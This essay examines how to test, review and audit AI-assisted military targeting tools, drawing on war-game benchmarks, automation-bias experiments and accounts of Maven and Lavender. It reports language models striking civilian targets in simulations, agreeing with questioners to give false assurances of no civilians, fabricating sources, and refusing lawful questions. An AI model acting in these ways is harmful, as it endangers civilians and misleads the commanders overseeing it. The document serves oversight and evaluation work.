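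To check whether wording affects the answer, testers ask about the same folder in several ways, such as "Is the house empty?", "Who lives there?" and "Confirm that there are no civilians." Manson notes that these models tend to agree with the questioner, so the last version is the most likely to produce a false assurance. If the answer changes in 15 of 100 folders, the commander's information in those 15 depends on how an analyst phrased the question. Testers should also repeat each question word for word, because models can answer identical questions differently.

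A model that always answered "unknown" would pass this test. So testers also change a fact while keeping the rest of the wording the same, and the answer should change. For example, they might add a neighbor's report that two families moved in last night.

Testers should check the calibration of a model's stated confidence as they would for any other forecast. They should check answers that report no civilians separately, because good results on easy questions about road names or building heights can hide overconfidence about whether people are present. The model generates its confidence percentage as text, like the rest of its answer, so an analyst has no reason to treat it as a measured probability unless testing supports doing so.

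### Two benchmarks of military decisions

Researchers have published at least two benchmarks, or standard tests, of how language models handle military decisions. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put models in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could take three actions from a list of 30, which included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets and five civilian targets, such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and set them in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the South China Sea.

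All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations. Results varied more between models than between regions, though only some of the differences between models were statistically clear.

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, used a quiz instead. They wrote 519 multiple-choice questions, with the help of language models, from US documents on the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and gave them to 21 models. Scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. Two of the models were also in Drinkall's simulations:

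| Model | Score on the ARMOR quiz | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.1% | about one-sixth | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 | not listed | about two-thirds | 3.47 |

GPT-4o tied for the best score on the rules but still struck civilian targets in about a third of its simulations. Being able to pick the right rule from a list evidently doesn't ensure that a model follows it over 14 turns. Drinkall also found that the strikes became more harmful as the crisis went on, which a test with single questions would have missed. The average casualty value of strikes on dual-use and civilian targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

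The simulations also have serious limits. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. There was no human group for comparison, but random choice gives a rough baseline. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and if they chose at random, about 42 would be strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama averaged only 3.47, so the models did mostly avoid civilians, though even one deliberate strike on a hospital full of patients is unacceptable. All three models are also well behind current ones.

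Neither benchmark tests whether a model can predict harm. One ARMOR question describes a target whose destruction "will likely result in 15 civilian casualties" and asks which legal rule applies. The correct answer restates the duties of proportionality and precautions, so a model can get it right without being able to estimate whether the strike would cause 15 casualties or 50. Drinkall also supplied the casualty values as inputs. He assigned each type of target the average from three past events, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital, so the models never had to estimate how many people were present.

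A test of prediction would give the model the file as it stood before a real strike, ask it to forecast civilian harm, and compare the forecast with the findings of a good investigation. The test would need a strike that the model's training data could not have covered, which rules out Hawija, Mosul and most other well-documented cases.

ARMOR found that some models refused to answer lawful questions, apparently because words like "engage" set off their safety filters. Refusals were uncommon, but they affect estimates directly. If a model skips a report because it describes dead children, the summary omits information an analyst needs, so testers should count a refusal as a missed report.

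### Who accredits the tools

The Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness, the Pentagon group that also handles weapon-effects data, accredits collateral damage software. Its approval presumably shows that a program applies the formal method and its tables correctly. That is useful, but a program can calculate correctly and still underestimate civilian casualties if it starts with too low a count of the people in the building.

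Imagery models have a separate scheme, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced as a pilot in September 2024. The agency analyzes satellite and aerial images for the US government, and the pilot is called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models, or AGAIM. NGA (2024) describes accreditation as an evaluation of how developers built and tested a model. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, linked accreditation to the risk of striking the wrong target. He said in DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) that positive identification decides whether the country might have to make "some sort of an apology".

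By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one from its own Maven program and one from a partner in the intelligence community, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in 'Year of AI,' Whitworth Says* (2025). The agency had also created a standard model card, a short document that normally describes a model's purpose, data and test results. In May 2026 it invited companies to submit computer vision models in a campaign that ran through July 21, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

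The accreditation process takes 90 days. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* explains that accredited models are considered vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts. This gives companies an incentive to tune their models to the test, which is another reason to keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly. NGA also has a conflict of interest when it accredits a model from its own program, so an outside tester would be more convincing.

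The public accounts of the scheme give no maximum rate of missed civilians. An accredited model may be very good, but a commander can't tell from the accreditation whether it finds children at dusk in a particular town. One of the two schemes covers the calculation and the other mainly covers images, so an estimate of occupancy from phone signals might go through neither.

### When the vendor updates the software

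Neither accreditation scheme has a clear public rule on whether an approval still holds after an update. The safest rule is that approval applies only to the version that testers examined, but this is hard to follow in a war. If accreditation takes 90 days and staff retrain a model overnight, as they did in 2022, the approved version may be out of use before the next approval is finished.

An update can do harm even when it improves average accuracy. Suppose the old version missed civilians in 100 of 1,000 scenes and the new one misses them in 90. The new version may have fixed 50 of the old misses and added 40 new ones. If most of the 40 are scenes with tents, the update has made the software more dangerous for displaced families. Testers can discover this only by running both versions on the same scenes and checking each scene where the answers differ.

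This comparison can be largely automated, so a military could require it for every update, including changes to sensitivity, instructions or data sources. Maven drew on 179 data sources in one regional command in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. If the new version exceeds any error limit, the military goes back to the old one. A new underlying model should get the full test.

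Palantir says its software is "model-agnostic", meaning it can run with different companies' language models. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that connecting a new model to classified systems still takes a lot of work. But Michael has promised never again to depend on a single model, so testers should expect models to be replaced. Each new model will need its own test results for fabricated sources, wording and confidence.

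### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon cut its independent test office while its use of AI in targeting was growing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of major weapon systems and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. In May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Hegseth said a review had found redundant work. Former officials told Defense One that the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not.

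A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee programs. The remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) quotes more of the auditors' figures. Authorized civilian positions fell from 126 to 30, and programs under oversight from 265 to 173. The reorganization also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which managed its test data. Without access to the data, staff had trouble overseeing programs for about two months.

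It is unclear whether Maven is one of the 173 programs. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget but doesn't by itself guarantee an independent test. Auditors also warned that the military services might be using faster acquisition routes to avoid operational testing. Only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on one of those routes were on the office's oversight list as of February.

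Outsiders can also see less of the test results now. Congress had asked the office to report on how the cuts affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By July 31, the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website. Even if Congress requires tests of targeting software, as some members have proposed, the Pentagon will still need people with the time and expertise to run them.

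## Checking whether human approval catches the errors

Having a person approve every strike protects against faulty targeting software only if that person notices when the software is wrong. Militaries usually cite this approval when critics raise concerns about the software. Testers should therefore measure the reviewer and the software together. Good software with an inattentive reviewer may let more errors through than mediocre software with a careful one.

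### The catch rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong estimates that a reviewer stops. It determines how many errors reach the strike:

> Errors left = cases × AI error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If software misses civilians in 50 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer with separate evidence, such as a recent report from a neighbor, might catch 30 of those errors and miss 20. A reviewer who watches the same video the software analyzed might catch 5 and miss 45, because the video doesn't show a family under a roof.

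The reviewer's evidence can matter more than the quality of the software. If engineers halved the software's error rate to 2.5% but the reviewer still watched the same video, 22 or 23 errors would remain. Keeping the old software and giving the reviewer separate evidence would leave slightly fewer errors.

Adding reviewers helps only if they also have new information. A second independent reviewer who also catches 60% would reduce the 20 remaining errors to eight. But if both work from the same report, the second will miss most of the errors the first missed. If an analyst, a lawyer, a board and a commander all review a strike file by reading the same summary, their reviews may be closer to one independent check than to four.

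A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of the share of errors they catch. If 50 of 1,000 estimates are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 50 and one who rejects 50 at random both approve 950, but the second would catch only two or three errors on average. A validator also has to count the correct estimates that a reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

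### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a well-known early test of this bias in decisions to kill. Participants played a drone operator in 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though nobody told the participants this. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

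The first experiment had 135 participants and the second had 423. When the robot disagreed with them, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. An accuracy of 41.3% is worse than guessing. This can happen because people who are usually right will usually still be right when a random adviser contradicts them, so changing their answer usually makes it wrong.

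Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Several teams have since run experiments with military participants, and the results look quite different from Holbrook's.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and done the same task in 2022. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%.

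These percentages seem to cover all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. In a model limited to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, which are closer to what a validator needs. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because it apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

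The cadets cared little whether the advice came from a person or a machine, but they switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the testing claim is true, but if an accreditation never measured missed civilians, it could lead officers to trust the software where it is weakest.

A team in Israel tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information removed this difference. The team found no automation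 bias.

This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines. But the reported results are about willingness to approve, and a validator needs to know whether people rejected the recommendations that were wrong. A reviewer who distrusts software and rejects 30% of its recommendations at random will catch only 30% of its errors. The added detail made participants more willing to follow the software, which helps civilians only when the software is right.

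An Australian experiment did include deliberate errors. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 short clips each. In each clip, a person carrying an object such as a rifle or a camera approached friendly troops, and the cadets decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, though a small effect could easily go unnoticed with 81 people.

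The results probably differ partly because the Australian cadets could see more for themselves. They watched the person on the screen and seemed to trust what they saw. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a glimpse, and those who deferred to the robot had been less sure of their first answer than those who didn't. An officer judging whether a family is inside a closed house is probably in a situation closer to that of Holbrook's participants, even if the officer's training is closer to the cadets'.

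### How far the participants resemble targeting staff

The cadets in the West Point study were future junior officers with an average age under 23, not certified collateral damage analysts or the commanders who approve strikes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it was more precise, when humans kept some control and when there was international oversight. But the survey asked about trust in AI for strategic decisions and didn't test whether the officers would notice a mistake.

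Working conditions in these studies differ from those in real strike approval at least as much as the participants differ from real reviewers. Participants made a handful of decisions and knew researchers were watching. About half the advice in Holbrook's experiments was wrong, while a reviewer whose software is right 95% of the time may stop checking its output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

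The experiments also mostly test whether people follow a wrong alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether people fail to act when the machine gives no alert. That case is probably more important for civilian harm, because the typical dangerous output is that no civilians are present.

Reviewers can also cause deaths by distrusting software that is right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A test of reviewers therefore needs cases in which the software is right and the officer's first impression is wrong.

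### Minutes per target

According to Just Security, the reported pace on the first day in Iran, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, was ten times what US forces could have processed before Maven. The figure in the Pentagon's sworn statement about Grok, 2,000 targets in 96 hours, averages 500 a day. Both figures can be right if the pace fell after the first day, or if the statement covers only the strikes Grok supported.

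The number of people who reviewed these targets is not public, but the time available follows from any assumed staffing:

> Minutes per target = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ targets

With 12-hour shifts, it comes to this:

| Reviewers on duty each day | 1,000 targets a day | 500 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 200 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
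| 2,000 | 24 hours | 48 hours |

The second row matches the size of the Maven targeting cell in the 2023 and 2024 exercises, and the last row roughly matches the size of the Iraq war cell whose output the Maven cell equaled. The 14 minutes would have to cover all the work on a target, including choosing the weapon. The first row assumes that the same commander must approve every strike.

These figures may be too pessimistic for fixed targets, which analysts can study for years before a war. But earlier study doesn't show who is in the building on the day of the strike, and it can be badly out of date, as it was in Minab. In Gaza, tracing the phones of a building's known residents could take more than an hour. At an hour per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 84 people a 12-hour shift.

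The number of errors also grows with the number of targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If 5% of the estimates are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, they would miss two errors a year in the human-led process and 365 with the AI system. This assumes that reviewers check 50 targets a day as carefully as they check two a week. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

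### Lavender

The best-known account of hurried approval concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza to identify members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to an April 2024 investigation in +972 Magazine, which Wolf summarizes, Lavender scored most residents from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a threshold as a target. A human operator then checked only that the person was male, because neither group had any known female operatives. Wolf cautions that the facts are disputed.

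According to the paper on the Israeli experiment, as quoted in a comment on Schneier's post, Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets, and operators reportedly approved some in as little as 20 seconds. The journalist Jacob Ward, quoted in *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), says the military accepted a 10% error rate.

If all this is right, and 10% is the share of proposed targets who weren't militants, Lavender wrongly proposed about 3,700 people. Checking that each target was a man would catch only the women among them. If one in ten of them was a woman, the catch rate would be 10%, and about 3,330 people would wrongly stay on the list. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 proposed targets in about 206 hours. Spending more time on each target would hardly have helped if the operator still checked only for sex.

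The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts. It told The Washington Post, in a story carried by the NZ Herald, that if anything the tools have "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official said that an officer has to sign off on every recommendation. But an officer could do that in 20 seconds, so the requirement doesn't establish how carefully anyone checks the recommendations.

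Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. A former British officer quoted in The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) broadly agrees, saying that 80% probability was generally enough to confirm a target, but that the threshold could be 95% for a low-value target and as low as 60% for a high-value one. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports of checks under a minute more seriously, and suggests that automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets all contributed.

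In the catch-rate formula, a lower threshold increases the number of mistakes that reach reviewers, and a weaker review increases the share of those mistakes that get approved. If the stated probabilities are accurate, a target accepted at 60% has a 40% chance of being the wrong person, and a reviewer with no other evidence can't tell which of these targets are wrong. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the threshold, the time spent on each approval and the share of proposals that officers rejected.

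The Israeli experiment, which found no undue trust in software, doesn't refute these reports. A commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew they were under scrutiny. The participants also didn't have thousands of cases waiting.

### What a reasonable commander may rely on

The legal test for a commander's decision on proportionality is what a trained and competent commander would have decided with the same information. This raises the question of whether such a commander would accept a casualty estimate from a machine.

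Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that such estimates can weaken the judgment the law requires. Besides automation bias, she worries about anchoring, where the first number people see pulls their later judgments toward it. If software estimates three casualties and a new report suggests 12, a commander might settle on six. She also expects commanders who keep following recommendations to lose the skill of assessing harm themselves. In her view, software continues a broader trend toward treating moral and legal judgments as calculations, of which the casualty cutoff value is one example. Radeljić (2026), in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza*, goes further, arguing that automation lets states deny intent and blame deaths on the machine.

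The counterargument is that commanders without software also have imperfect judgment. They rely on an old density table or a tired analyst or, as in Mosul in 2017, have no estimate at all. A model's estimate of 30 people in a building gives a commander something to weigh, even if the true number is 20. Dorsey herself accepts that these tools can help protect civilians. Commanders could also anchor on a human analyst's estimate of 3, so the problem isn't specific to AI.

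Wolf takes a position between the two. He argues that militaries have to take precautions when they design and configure a system, as well as during the final human review. On this view, a commander could reasonably rely more on software if others had chosen its features carefully and set a strict threshold. He accepts that a strict threshold has a military disadvantage, because fewer real targets will pass it.

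The reply seems right for the factual part of the decision, provided someone has measured the tool's errors. A commander who knows that a model misses 2% of occupied houses in this kind of district, and that reviewers catch half of those misses, has much more reason to rely on it than one who knows only that it is accredited. But a better estimate doesn't resolve Dorsey's objection about proportionality, because an error rate can't determine how many deaths a target is worth.

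### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch errors is to give them estimates that testers know are wrong. Testers could take the file on an occupied house, change the software's estimate from eight people to zero, and leave the evidence of the family where a careful reader would find it. They would then count how many reviewers stop the case. These tests should be run in exercises or on copies of old files, so that a planted error can never lead to a real strike.

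The Australian design is a good model because the same scenes appeared with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. Cases without AI output show how well reviewers perform without it. If they find 70% of hidden families unaided but only 40% after the software has reported an empty house, the software is making them worse at detecting hidden families.

Planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will be more alert than in an operation, but testers need enough of them to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, it runs from about 50% to 70%. To plant 100 errors at a realistic rate of 5%, testers need 2,000 cases, which they can spread over many reviewers and several exercises.

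Testers should run some of these cases late in a shift, with a long queue and a commander asking for targets, because a catch rate measured in calm conditions probably won't hold on the first day of a war. They should also report the catch rate separately for each type of error, since a reviewer may catch every mislabeled school but almost never notice that the estimate left out a family.

### Blind estimates and ranges

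Blind second estimates help to score past strikes, and they can also check the software before a strike if the second analyst hasn't seen its answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before people see an AI's advice. That alone may not be enough, because their participants gave an answer first and still abandoned it in most disagreements. The second analyst's estimate should therefore go on record, and if the two estimates differ widely, someone should look for new evidence. The analyst shouldn't be able to close the gap simply by changing the number.

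Some of the second estimates should come from people who haven't used the AI software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. An analyst who has used the same software for months may likewise repeat its errors when making an estimate without it.

Blind estimates take time, but a military can learn a lot from a random sample. Re-estimating 5% of 1,000 daily targets at an hour each would take 50 hours a day, or about four analysts working 12-hour shifts. The analysts should sample a larger share of the targets where the software reports nobody present.

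Showing a range may make reviewers more cautious than showing a single number, but extra information can also reassure people. Kahn and colleagues note that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Testers can check the effect of a range by giving half the reviewers an estimate of "3" and the other half "most likely 3, possibly as many as 12" for the same files. The range is better if reviewers who see it reject more of the wrong estimates without rejecting many more of the right ones.

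The same setup measures anchoring. Testers give two groups identical evidence, but tell one that the software estimates 2 casualties and the other 12, then ask each reviewer for their own estimate. If the groups' averages are 5 and 9, a 10-casualty difference in the software's estimate has shifted the reviewers' average by 4. If the averages are 2 and 12, the reviewers are only repeating the software's estimate.

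## Auditing strikes, systems and whole campaigns

In an audit, people who did not build or use the system examine records and outcomes. They may need to find out why one strike went wrong, how often a system fails, or whether AI support reduced harm across a whole campaign, and each of these questions requires different evidence.

### The record of a single strike

On the night of February 2, 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. In al-Qaim, Iraq, a missile destroyed a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing near it. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped identify that night's targets.

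Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked whether AI had contributed to the death, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

Jessica Dorsey, the law professor who wrote about proportionality and automation, told The Independent for *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that this answer implies the military isn't keeping records of its targeting assessments. It's also possible that the records exist but the people who assess civilian harm don't see them. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US harm assessments, says they haven't covered the technology used to choose targets. Central Command also said it had found no errors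 in the collateral damage estimate process. That could be true of the procedure, but outsiders can't compare the estimate with the death because the estimate isn't public.

An auditor could answer the journalists' question in minutes if every strike had a record like this one, which uses the apartment house from the earlier example:

| What to record | Example entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
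| Target and evidence | Command post next door, last confirmed 9 days ago | Whether the identification was current |
| Software and version | Occupancy model 4.2, standard settings | Whether testers had approved that version |
| Inputs and their dates | Satellite image, 12 days old; density data, 3 years old | Which information was out of date |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 6 casualties, 90% upper limit 14 | Whether the outcome fell within the range |
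| Human changes | Analyst cut the density from 8 to 4; new estimate 3; no reason given | Whether a person or the software made the error |
| Approver | Local commander, four minutes' review, saw only "3" | Whether the right person decided, and on what information |
| Outcome | 9 casualties; site visit and interviews | How far off the estimate was, and how good the evidence is |

The final estimate was six casualties too low. Because the software used the wrong density, it would have estimated 6 casualties, which was three too low. The analyst's change lowered the estimate to 3 and accounts for the rest of the error. With a cutoff of 5, that change also kept the decision from going to a higher commander. If the file contained only the final number, an auditor might blame the software for the whole error.

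The auditor can also rerun the stored software on the stored inputs, changing one input at a time. If newer density data raise the estimate from 6 to 9, the error probably came from the old data. This works only if the military keeps old versions of the software, which its contracts with vendors should allow. A language model may write a different summary each time, so the file must also contain the original output.

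Staff can't record all of this by hand. Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, suggests requiring AI systems to log every input and output automatically, as flight recorders do in airliners. Whitworth's agency already had a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If software copied that label into each strike file, a spokesperson could at least say whether AI had contributed to the intelligence.

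### Sampling strikes that nobody complained about

Complaints are a poor guide to how often a system fails, so auditors need to draw strikes at random from the full list.

In a hypothetical audit, auditors investigate 200 strikes drawn at random from 10,000 that a system forecast would harm no civilians. They find that six did. The sample's failure rate is 3%, which suggests about 300 failures among the 10,000. Because the sample contains only six failures, the 95% interval is wide, from about 1.1% to 6.4%, or roughly 110 to 640 strikes. If the military had acknowledged 40 such strikes, even the low end would be nearly three times its figure.

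Whether the system passes depends on the limit testers set beforehand. If the limit was 1%, the system has very probably exceeded it, since a system with a true failure rate of 1% would produce six or more failures in 200 strikes less than 2% of the time. If the limit was 2%, a system right at the limit would produce that many about 21% of the time, so the auditors need a bigger sample. If they found 24 failures in 800 strikes, the rate would still be 3%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.9% to 4.4%.

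Auditors won't be able to reach some sites. If they can't assess 40 of the 200 and find six failures among the rest, the sample's failure rate could be from 3%, if no one was harmed at any of the 40, to 23%, if someone was harmed at every one. They shouldn't replace those 40 with sites that are easier to visit, because the estimates may have been worst in the places that are dangerous to reach.

Sampling some kinds of strikes more heavily often makes sense, as long as auditors weight the results by the number of strikes of each kind. Suppose 9,000 of the strikes were in nearly empty districts and 1,000 in crowded ones, and auditors investigate 100 of each. They find one failure in the empty districts and eight in the crowded ones. The best estimate is 90 failures in the empty districts and 80 in the crowded ones, or 1.7% of all 10,000 strikes. Dividing nine by 200 would give 4.5%, which is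 too high for the system as a whole and too low for the crowded districts, where the estimated rate is 8%.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal carried out something close to such an audit in Iraq for The New York Times' *The Uncounted* (2017). They visited the site of every air strike they could identify in three areas recently retaken from the Islamic State, 103 in all, and found that about one in five had killed civilians. In the US-led coalition's data, the rate was about one in 157, or 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq. Khan said in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 civilian deaths she and Gopal found.

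The Iraqi air force also bombed these areas, so some of the 103 strikes may not have been the coalition's. But when Khan and Gopal counted only the 30 sites within 50 meters of a strike in the coalition's log, they found that strikes had killed civilians at six of them, again one in five. With so few strikes, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 39%, though even 8% is about 12 times the official rate.

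The true uncertainty is larger because the journalists chose the three areas rather than drawing them at random. In downtown Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians, so the rate in the other two areas together must have been much lower. Khan and Gopal think their choice made the total too low, if anything. They left out west Mosul, where the bombing was heavier, and the coalition had better informants in their three areas than in some other provinces.

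Their visits also give a rough idea of how common misidentification was, which can't be worked out from the share of harmful incidents alone. In about half of the deadly strikes, or about one in ten strikes overall, they found no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. The one-in-ten figure is too high if fighters had sometimes left without a trace, and too low if other strikes hit the wrong building when it was empty.

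An audit also needs a complete list of strikes to draw from. An Air Force captain told the reporters that the coalition had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. But the coalition had posted a video of a direct hit on Qaiyara's water plant, and the nearest strike in its log was 600 meters away. Another video showed a hit on the town's main bridge, 150 meters from the nearest logged strike. A spokesman explained that the coalition had hit several targets within an hour but had logged only one. Auditors should therefore compare the strike log with aircraft and weapon records before they draw a sample.

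### Watching for drift

A system that passed its audit in March may fail in June because people have moved or the weather has changed. This gradual distribution shift is called drift. Since investigations take weeks or months, auditors should also track figures available within hours, such as the average age of the images, the gap between the software's estimates and those analysts make without seeing them, and the share of houses in which the software finds nobody. If that share jumps from 60% to 85% in a week, families may have fled, or dust may be blocking the cameras. Someone should find out which before commanders rely on the new estimates.

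Outcomes then show whether the forecasts have become worse. Suppose the limit is one failure per 100 strikes forecast to harm no one. Auditors investigate 100 such strikes at random each month, and the military agrees to suspend the system after any month with four or more failures. If the true failure rate has risen to 5%, this rule has a 74% chance of stopping the system in the first month and a 93% chance within two. If the true rate is still 1%, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month and about 20% over a year. A stricter rule would catch drift sooner but stop good systems more often.

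Units also have to pool their reports. Kwik imagines a drone that misidentifies civilians in local dress because of a flaw that testing missed. Several platoons each see a mistake or two and dismiss it as an accident. If ten platoons each have one failure in 20 strikes, no single platoon has much reason to worry, because a system with a 1% failure rate would produce one failure for about one platoon in six. But the chance of that system failing ten times in 200 strikes is less than 1 in 10,000. Some draft laws would create shared incident repositories, which could help auditors notice such patterns.

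Most rules on repeat weapon reviews require one when the weapon or its use changes. In Kwik's example, the drone and its surroundings stay the same, and only the users' knowledge changes. An approval tied to a software version should therefore also lapse when new evidence shows that the version has a serious flaw.

### When to suspend a system

Hudson wants Congress to adopt a "civilian stop rule" for AI-assisted targeting. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the system would be suspended in comparable missions until an independent review had examined the data and approvals. The military would also have to explain the system's role publicly. According to Hudson, the International Committee of the Red Cross has likewise recommended retesting or suspending systems when concerns about safety, reliability or legality arise.

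Pentagon leaders see delay as dangerous. Secretary Hegseth said in remarks carried by Air University, the Air Force's education center, that "speed wins" and that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks. In a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment".

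A stop rule has military drawbacks. Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, so turning it off would have slowed nearly the whole campaign, including strikes on launchers that were about to fire. Analysts who went back to working by hand might also make worse estimates. And an enemy could fake an incident, or put civilians in danger, to get the software suspended.

These drawbacks are mostly reasons not to shut the system down completely. After Minab, for example, the military could have paused strikes on fixed sites whose database entries nobody had checked recently, and continued to attack mobile launchers. If software wrongly reports that houses are empty, analysts can stop using it to rule out the presence of civilians but still let it add people to an estimate. Delaying a strike by a day usually matters less for a building than for a launcher, which can move. Finding more targets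 quickly is also less useful if some of the extra targets turn out to be schools.

Hudson compares the rule to the "error budget" in software engineering. When a service fails more often than agreed, its engineers stop releasing new features until they have fixed the problem, but they usually keep the service running. A military could similarly begin by freezing updates and new uses. That would not have protected the school in Minab, where the problem was an old entry.

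The best rule would probably have two triggers. Credible evidence of a grave incident would start a short, narrow pause, with an exception for urgent defense. Too many failures in the random sample would start a longer suspension. An enemy can't easily manipulate the second trigger without knowing which strikes the auditors will sample. Hudson doesn't define "grave" or say who judges the evidence. Both questions should be settled before a war, when nobody knows which strike the rule will apply to.

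The military must also decide what ends a suspension. Kwik describes a hypothetical language model that advises on targets. Officers under pressure write urgent prompts, the model starts to favor speed over accuracy, and many of the approved targets turn out to be civilians. Kwik thinks commanders should suspend the model even before anyone knows the cause. If engineers then trace the errors to the urgent wording, the military could tell officers to avoid certain words. Kwik would still keep the model out of use until testers had checked how it responds to anger, enthusiasm and other emotions. He acknowledges that such monitoring takes people and surveillance away from other work, and that the decision depends partly on how badly a mission needs the system.

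### Somalia after Maven arrived

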